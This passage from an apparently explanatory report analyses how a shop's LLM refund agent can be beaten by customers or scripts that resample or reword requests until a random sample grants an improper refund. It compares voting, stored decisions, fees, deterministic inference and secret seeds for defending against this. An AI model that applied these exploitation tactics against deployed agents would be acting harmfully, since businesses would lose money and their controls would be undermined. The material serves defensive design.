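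The certified mode used far more samples. In simulations with a lead of 0.8, the same as in the headphone case, the version that the theorems cover used an average of 997 of the 1,000 samples allowed. A less cautious stopping rule reduced this to 90, with no errors observed, but lost part of the guarantee. With a lead of 0.4, the fully certified version declined 97% of the time. Huang and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of about eight samples for a lead of 0.8 and ε = 5%, so most of the 997 came from cautious assumptions in BARS and its proof.

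All these methods count final answers. Huang and colleagues' ASC-D instead uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer at the end of a chain, so a chain that gives "refuse" a probability of 0.6 counts less toward refusal than one that gives it 0.99. With the same kind of limit on error, ASC-D used 46.4% to 95.6% fewer samples than rules based on answers alone. When every chain reports similar probabilities, the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ².

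The largest savings came from an artificial test in which Huang and colleagues flattened the recorded answer probabilities to bring the leading answers closer together. The 95.6% figure comes from the most extreme setting. At the model's natural setting, ASC-D certified 90.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's most common answers within 128 samples, compared with 89.3% for the adapted version of CITE. The gain was larger for Llama-3.2-1B (56.6% against 37.5%). If a model's reasoning already determines its answer, the final probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and add little information beyond the answer itself. A shop would also need a provider that supplies those probabilities.

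### Choosing the number of votes

Let c be the cost of one sample, h the share of requests that are hostile, and L the loss from one improper refund. The average cost per request is

c·k + h·q(k)·L.

Here c is one cent, close to the price of an extra GPT-6 Sol sample in the earlier example. With h = 1% and p = 0.1, the total cost in cents is as follows.

| Votes, k | Sampling | Total if L = $100 | Total if L = $10,000 |
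|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.0 | 1,001 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8 | 283 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.9 | 91 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.3 | 34 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.1 | 17.9 |
| 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 13.96 |
| 13 | 13 | 13.0 | 13.99 |

Three votes are best for the $100 loss and eleven for the $10,000 loss, although five and thirteen cost almost the same. A shop should keep adding pairs of votes as long as each pair lowers q(k) by more than 2c/(hL). At p = 0.1, each pair cuts q(k) to roughly a third of its previous value, so a tenfold larger loss justifies only about four more votes.

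Adaptive stopping, which ends the vote once one answer leads by a set number of votes, lowers the total cost further. If honest requests are as clear-cut as the hostile ones, stopping at a lead of two reduces the cost to 3.7 cents for the $100 loss, and stopping at a lead of five reduces it to 6.4 cents for the $10,000 loss.

The answer depends much more on p. At p = 0.4 and L = $100, the best fixed vote has about eleven samples, but it only lowers the total from 41 cents to 36. With L = $10,000, the best vote has around 165 samples.

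Voting also helps honest customers, and this benefit can matter more than protection against the hostile 1%. Suppose every honest customer is entitled to a refund, each sample wrongly refuses it with probability 0.1, and a wrongful refusal costs the shop $5 in lost goodwill. With L = $100, the best number of votes then rises from three to seven, mostly because the extra votes prevent wrongful refusals.

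A shop might instead try several values of k on test requests and keep the one that does best. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, show why the winning score then looks better than it should. The usual upper limit on the chosen setting's error rate is meant to be too low at most 5% of the time. In up to 22.5% of their random splits of the test data, it was lower than the error rate on the remaining questions. They give a correction for both error and cost that stays valid however often someone checks the results. If a shop compares three settings and the chosen one makes no mistakes on 256 requests, the corrected upper limit on its error rate is 7.0%. With no mistakes on 1,024 requests, the limit is 2.1%.

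Those limits are far too loose to confirm a tail probability of one in a million, and they apply to the average request, not the worst one. For a probability that small, the shop has to rely on the binomial formula.

### When does an attack stop paying?

The cost formula treats h as fixed, but a resampler decides how often to ask. Let V be what the attacker gains from one success and t the cost of one try, including the attacker's time. Another try is worth q(k)·V on average, so the attack stops paying when

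q(k)·V < t.

For $100 headphones at p = 0.1, a try is worth $10 against a single sample, 86 cents against five votes and 3 cents against eleven. A person who values the time for each try at 50 cents would lose money against seven votes. A script that pays a tenth of a cent per try would still profit against seventeen, and needs nineteen to deter it. If the prize were $10,000, the same script would need 27. Chernoff's bound gives a number of votes that is always enough:

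k ≥ 2 ln(V/t) / ln(1/(4p(1 − p))).

The number of votes needed grows with the logarithm of the prize, so the shop needs only eight more votes here for a prize a hundred times larger. But if a resampler finds a version of the request with p = 0.4, the shop needs about 450 votes against the script instead of nineteen. If p is one half or more, extra votes never make the attack unprofitable. V should also include the value of reusing or sharing a wording that works.

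An unprofitable attack can still be expensive for the shop, which pays for every sample in the vote each time the attacker sends a message. Against eleven votes, a script that keeps trying until it succeeds needs about 3,400 tries on average. At one cent per sample, the shop spends about $372 on sampling before it loses the $100 headphones, while the script's owner spends about $3.40. With nineteen votes, the owner would spend about $250 on average to gain $100, but the shop would spend more than $48,000. Voting alone therefore deters attackers who care about profit and know the odds, but adding votes lets someone who just wants to cause damage run up a larger bill with each message.

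### Strong models gain little accuracy

Loo argues that self-consistency has become wasteful as models have improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gained only 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, when the number of samples rose from one to twenty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about fifteen times as many tokens as one sample. Flash-Lite's accuracy on the same problems stopped improving at around ten samples and dropped slightly with more than fifteen.

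The tests were small. Loo used 250 questions for Flash-Lite, so its 0.4-point gain is one question. A second model read the reasoning chains and picked the answer it judged most consistent, without counting votes. The decline beyond fifteen samples could come from that model's judgement, from chance, or from problems where the most common answer was wrong. If a problem has two possible answers and the right one is more likely, adding pairs of votes cannot make an actual majority vote less accurate.

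Voting raised the Pro model's accuracy only from 98% to 99.6%, but that removed four in five of its errors. If those errors were independent lapses, someone who asks repeatedly would need five times as many tries to get a wrong answer. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so this is a drop from at most ten errors to two, and Loo did not repeat the whole vote to see how often its answer changed.

Loo recommends saving extra samples for problems that a model cannot solve reliably in one attempt. That suits someone who wants higher benchmark scores, but a shop defending against repeated asking has nearly the opposite priorities. If a single sample grants an improper refund 2% of the time, three votes reduce that to 0.12%. A customer who keeps asking then needs about 845 tries on average instead of 50, even though measured accuracy rises by less than two percentage points. If the chance is 45%, three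 votes only reduce it to 43%, so the same two extra samples give almost no protection on the request where the model is least reliable.

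## Can a defence other than voting do the job more cheaply?

For the headphone refund, storing the first decision under the order number takes less compute than voting and makes asking again about that order pointless. It also makes a wrong first decision permanent, so the shop still has a reason to vote before storing it. Attempt limits, deterministic output and secret random seeds can also take less compute than drawing eleven samples per request, but each fails against some kind of resampler.

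The table assumes p = 0.1 and a customer who sends the same message a hundred times. Its probabilities, and those for the refund agent below, are this report's own calculations.

| Defence | Cost | Chance of a refund | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 sample per try | 99.997% | Anyone who keeps asking |
| Vote of 11 | 11 samples per try | 2.9% | A script that asks thousands of times |
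| Store the first decision | 1 sample per order | 10% | Someone with many orders |
| Allow three tries | Up to 3 samples per order | 27% | Someone with several orders |
| Deterministic output | 1 sample per try, with about 1.3 to 1.6 times the computing time | 0% or 100% | Someone who rewords the request |
| Secret seed for each request | Same as deterministic output | 10% | Someone who rewords the request |
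| Vote of 11, then store | 11 samples per order | 0.03% | Someone with thousands of orders |

### Storing the first decision

The shop saves the agent's decision with the order and returns it whenever anyone asks about that order again. The order number is a better key than the customer's account or the text of the message, because a customer can't change it by opening a new account or rewording the story. Someone with ten orders still gets ten tries, and a 65% chance of at least one refund. Saving decisions is a much weaker defence where nothing links one try to the next, for example when an anonymous visitor negotiates a price.

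Storing the agent's decision also makes mistakes against honest customers permanent. If each sample grants a justified refund with probability 0.9, one honest customer in ten is refused and cannot change that by asking again. Taking a majority vote of five samples before storing the result cuts the rates of wrongful refusals and wrongful refunds to 0.9% each.

The shop could store the votes instead of the verdict. On each new try, the agent draws more samples, adds them to a running tally for the order, and pays once "grant" leads by a votes over all tries. If p is below one half, the chance that this ever happens is at most

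(p / (1 − p))^a.

If the shop keeps a running tally and grants a refund only when votes for it lead by three, a resampler whose samples each grant the refund with probability p = 0.1 has a one in 729 chance of ever getting it, however many times they ask. That chance rises to 30% at p = 0.4, and at one half or above a resampler who keeps asking always succeeds. An honest customer whose samples grant the refund with probability 0.9 will eventually reach the lead, after an average of 3.75 samples. However, old votes still count against a customer who returns with real new evidence, such as a photograph of a fault. The shop could reset the tally for new evidence, but a resampler could then invent evidence to get a reset.

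Academic conferences face a similar problem, because reviewers' judgements are noisy and authors can resubmit a rejected paper. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, modelled limits on resubmission and a rule that resubmitted papers must include their past reviews. The rule about past reviews reduced the reviewing work and left the quality of accepted papers the same or slightly better. The reduction was sometimes marginal, and they tested this rule only in a simple model where every paper is either good or bad.

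### Limiting or charging for tries

A limit on the number of tries lowers n but leaves q(k) unchanged. With three tries per order, the headphone customer succeeds 27% of the time against single samples, 2.5% against votes of five and 0.09% against votes of eleven. If single samples are right 90% of the time for an honest customer, that customer gets the refund within three tries 99.9% of the time. Compared with storing the first decision, a limit of three nearly triples the wrong payouts but almost eliminates wrongful refusals.

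A fee deters a profit-seeking resampler if it exceeds the average gain from a try. For the $100 headphones, that gain falls from $10 with a single sample to 3 cents with a majority vote over eleven samples. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off for drug approval. Suppose a trial costs a company $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. Cutting the chance of a false approval to 0.5% makes the trial unprofitable again. Voting likewise lowers the chance that a try succeeds, so the shop can charge a much smaller fee.

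The shop can spare honest customers most of the cost by returning the fee when it grants the refund. If the agent decides from a single sample, the fee then has to be just over $11.11 instead of $10, because the resampler gets the last fee back. But an honest customer pays only $1.23 on average, compared with $11.11 if the shop keeps every fee. With votes of five, the honest customer's average cost falls below one cent.

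One fee can also cover unlimited tries, provided the agent remembers its votes. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study applicants who pay once, keep gathering evidence and stop whenever they like. They prove that when the regulator pays only at the end, unqualified applicants cannot profit on average if and only if the reward divided by the fee is an e-process, a running measure of evidence. For an unqualified applicant, the average of an e-process is at most 1 under every stopping rule, and the probability that it ever reaches x is at most 1/x.

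In the refund example, if the probability p that a sample is "grant" is at most 0.1, then 9 raised to the lead of "grant" over "refuse" is an e-process. The chance that the lead ever reaches three is therefore at most 1 in 729 (9³). If the agent grants a $100 refund only at that lead, a one-time entry fee of 14 cents covers the expected payout, however often the customer asks. Without the tally, a customer who can ask without limit is certain to succeed eventually, so the one-time fee would have to be the full $100.

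Fees fall hardest on people with little money. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models students who can retake an admissions test once. Keeping the better result raises scores through luck alone, and wealthier students benefit more because they can afford the second attempt. A higher retake cost makes students prepare more for the first attempt. A fee might encourage customers to send all their evidence with their first request, but a customer who was wrongly refused and couldn't afford the fee would lose a refund they deserve.

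A waiting period limits repeated asking without charging anyone money. If the shop accepts one try per day for each order, a resampler facing majority votes over eleven samples needs more than nine years on average to succeed. But Zhang and colleagues found that authors' patience makes noisy reviewing easier to exploit, and a script can keep trying for far longer than an author would, on many orders at once.

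### Making the output deterministic

If an agent always gives the same answer to the same message, repeating the message achieves nothing. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee this, because the token scores can change between runs.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traced most of the variation in a language model's output to batching, not to the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. The same message can therefore get slightly different scores depending on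 how busy the server is.

The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". If a refund decision had split the same way, with the rarer text leading to payment, someone who kept asking would have needed 125 tries on average.

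Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, can add another source of variation. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of parts can depend on what other users are asking at the same time.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts then matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, then adopted the method, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34%. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a 24% to 36% loss of throughput in SGLang's deterministic mode, which means about 1.3 to 1.6 times the computing time per token.

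LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, and rewrites the text from the first token that differs. When one request in eleven needed a reproducible answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch by 56%, while LLM-42 stayed within 3% of normal speed. A shop could therefore reserve reproducible output for refund decisions. The slowdown may shrink further, since *EigenAI* (2026) reports deterministic matrix multiplication at 95% to 98% of the usual speed, although matrix multiplication is only one part of running a model.

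Current deterministic modes do not always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes in SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, by varying the batch, the way the server splits a long prompt and the reuse of stored computation. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, every configuration of both programs produced some mismatched scores. Mismatched scores don't always change a token, so these results don't measure how often a decision would change. Their own engine, whose design they verified with formal proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode but generated text faster than vLLM's.

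Changing the hardware or software can also change the answer. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) examines implementations that are each deterministic but give different results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) sets the order of additions according to the size of the calculation, so that different types of chip should give identical results. Without a similar method, a shop that spreads requests over several types of chip could give a resampler several draws.

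A deterministic agent can give the wrong answer every time. Suppose an agent opens by discussing the customer's loyalty with probability 0.3, and then always grants the refund in the same words. Otherwise it uses one of three openings about the expired return window, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and then always refuses, again in fixed words. Although 70% of samples refuse, the most likely single text grants the refund, because the refusals are split among three texts. Greedy decoding picks the loyalty opening and grants the refund every time, while a majority vote over eleven samples grants it 7.8% of the time.

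A customer can also reword the message until the agent's fixed answer is a refund, then reuse that wording with no risk of refusal. Testing is easier, though, because a tester needs only one run per wording to see what the agent will do.

### A secret seed for each request

Sampling software gets its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The shop could compute the seed from the text of the request and a secret key. Gond and colleagues describe a sampler in SGLang that already returns the same token given the same scores and seed. If the scores were also reproducible, every repeat of a request would produce the same reasoning and decision, even at a temperature of 1.

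The chance that a given message ever gets the refund is then p, or q(k) if the agent derives k different seeds and takes a vote. Even at a near tie, with p = 0.49 and 101 votes, the first try succeeds 42% of the time. With fresh randomness, at least one of ten tries would succeed 99.6% of the time, but with a fixed seed the chance stays at 42%.

Changing the wording gives the customer a new draw. If every wording has p = 0.1 and the agent takes five votes, someone who tries a hundred wordings succeeds 58% of the time, the same as if they had repeated one wording a hundred times without the seed. Adding a comma may be enough to get a new draw. The shop can ignore punctuation and spacing when it computes the seed, but it also has to remove them from the text the model reads. If the prompt included today's date, the customer would get a new draw each day.

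The key has to stay secret. Someone who knew it and could run the same model with the same prompt could test thousands of wordings privately, then send the shop one that works.

The idea resembles the shared randomness in replicable algorithms, where a common seed can supply the random choices for both runs, as Karbasi and colleagues note. Those runs still use different data, so they need many samples to agree near a tie. The shop's agent generates its own samples and can reproduce them exactly, so identical requests get the same answer without extra samples.

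Rewording is harder to defend against. Suppose p is 0.5 for every wording, and the shop draws a secret dividing line between 40% and 60% for each order, uses it for every rewording, and pays only if the share of grants exceeds it. Ten rewordings then succeed about 86% of the time with 101 votes and 54% with 10,001, compared with 99.9% under an ordinary majority. The shared line helps, but it takes a very large vote to bring the success rate close to that of a single try.

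### The case for random decisions

All the defences so far try to remove the randomness that the customer sees. Work on strategic classification, which studies applicants who alter their details to pass a test, finds that randomness can help the decision-maker. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants with a score of at least 50 are qualified, and raising a score by one point takes effort worth a third of the value of acceptance. A fixed cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because an applicant at 49 would need effort worth as much as acceptance itself to reach it. But qualified applicants at 50 and 51 must waste effort raising their scores.

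The chance of acceptance could instead rise gradually, from zero at a score of 48 to one third at 49, two thirds at 50 and certainty at 51. The benefit of each extra point would then exactly equal the effort needed to gain it, so nobody would have a reason to change their score. Some decisions would be wrong, but with equal numbers of people at each score, the errors would do less harm than the wasted effort did. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the most efficient random rule leaves nobody with a reason to manipulate their score.

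The random rule no longer deters cheating if applicants can retry for free. An applicant with a score of 49 who can apply ten times gets in 98% of the time. An applicant at 48, who had no reason to cheat before, can now gain almost the whole prize by spending a third of it to raise their score by one point. Braverman and Garg raise the related problem that, with several colleges, an applicant's overall chance of acceptance depends on how many there are. They also note that the law may require equal treatment of identical applicants, and that a decision-maker who sees nobody cheating will be tempted to drop the random rule.

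Geary and Gouk (2025) argue more generally in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a random one that always makes the same choice. The best random rule is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good rules that applicants cannot game in the same way. For example, a shop might randomly check either the delivery record or a photograph of the fault when a dishonest customer can fake either one but not both.

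The model assumes that each applicant applies once and considers the average outcome of a new random draw, whereas a resampler cares about the best outcome over many draws. If the random choice is made again on each try, a customer who fakes only the photograph succeeds half of the time on one try and 99.9% of the time within ten.

If the shop uses a secret seed to fix which check each order gets, customers can't predict the check, and identical retries don't help. But a refusal still reveals which check the shop used, so a customer who faked the wrong one can fake the other next time. Randomness therefore works best when the shop picks the check once per order and limits the number of tries.

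### What to combine with a vote

Storing the result is the best addition to a vote when the shop can recognise the order. At p = 0.45, a majority vote over eleven samples grants the refund 37% of the time, so at least one of a hundred tries would almost certainly succeed. Storing the first result keeps the chance at 37% however often the customer asks. Voting alone would need about 1,080 samples per try to keep the chance of any success in a hundred tries to 5%. Storage also prevents a script from running up the shop's bill. At one cent per sample, 3,400 requests about one order cost 11 cents in sampling instead of $374.

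If honest customers need a way to correct mistakes, the shop can allow two or three voted decisions per order, or keep a running tally, and send later appeals to a human. A fee or waiting period on each try suits requests that have no order number, as long as the resampler can't avoid it by opening a new account.

A secret seed works well with a vote for anonymous requests if the shop controls the software that runs the model. The seed gives each of the eleven chains its own random numbers and reproduces all eleven when a request is repeated. Temperature zero does not work well with a vote, because fully deterministic output makes all eleven chains identical, and the shop pays for eleven copies of one answer.

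If the agent grants an improper refund in most of its samples, none of these combinations makes the first decision safe. For the headphones, a few lines of code comparing the purchase date with the thirty-day limit would block the refund regardless of the model's output. The model or a person would still have to decide claims that depend on judgement, such as a fault reported two days late.
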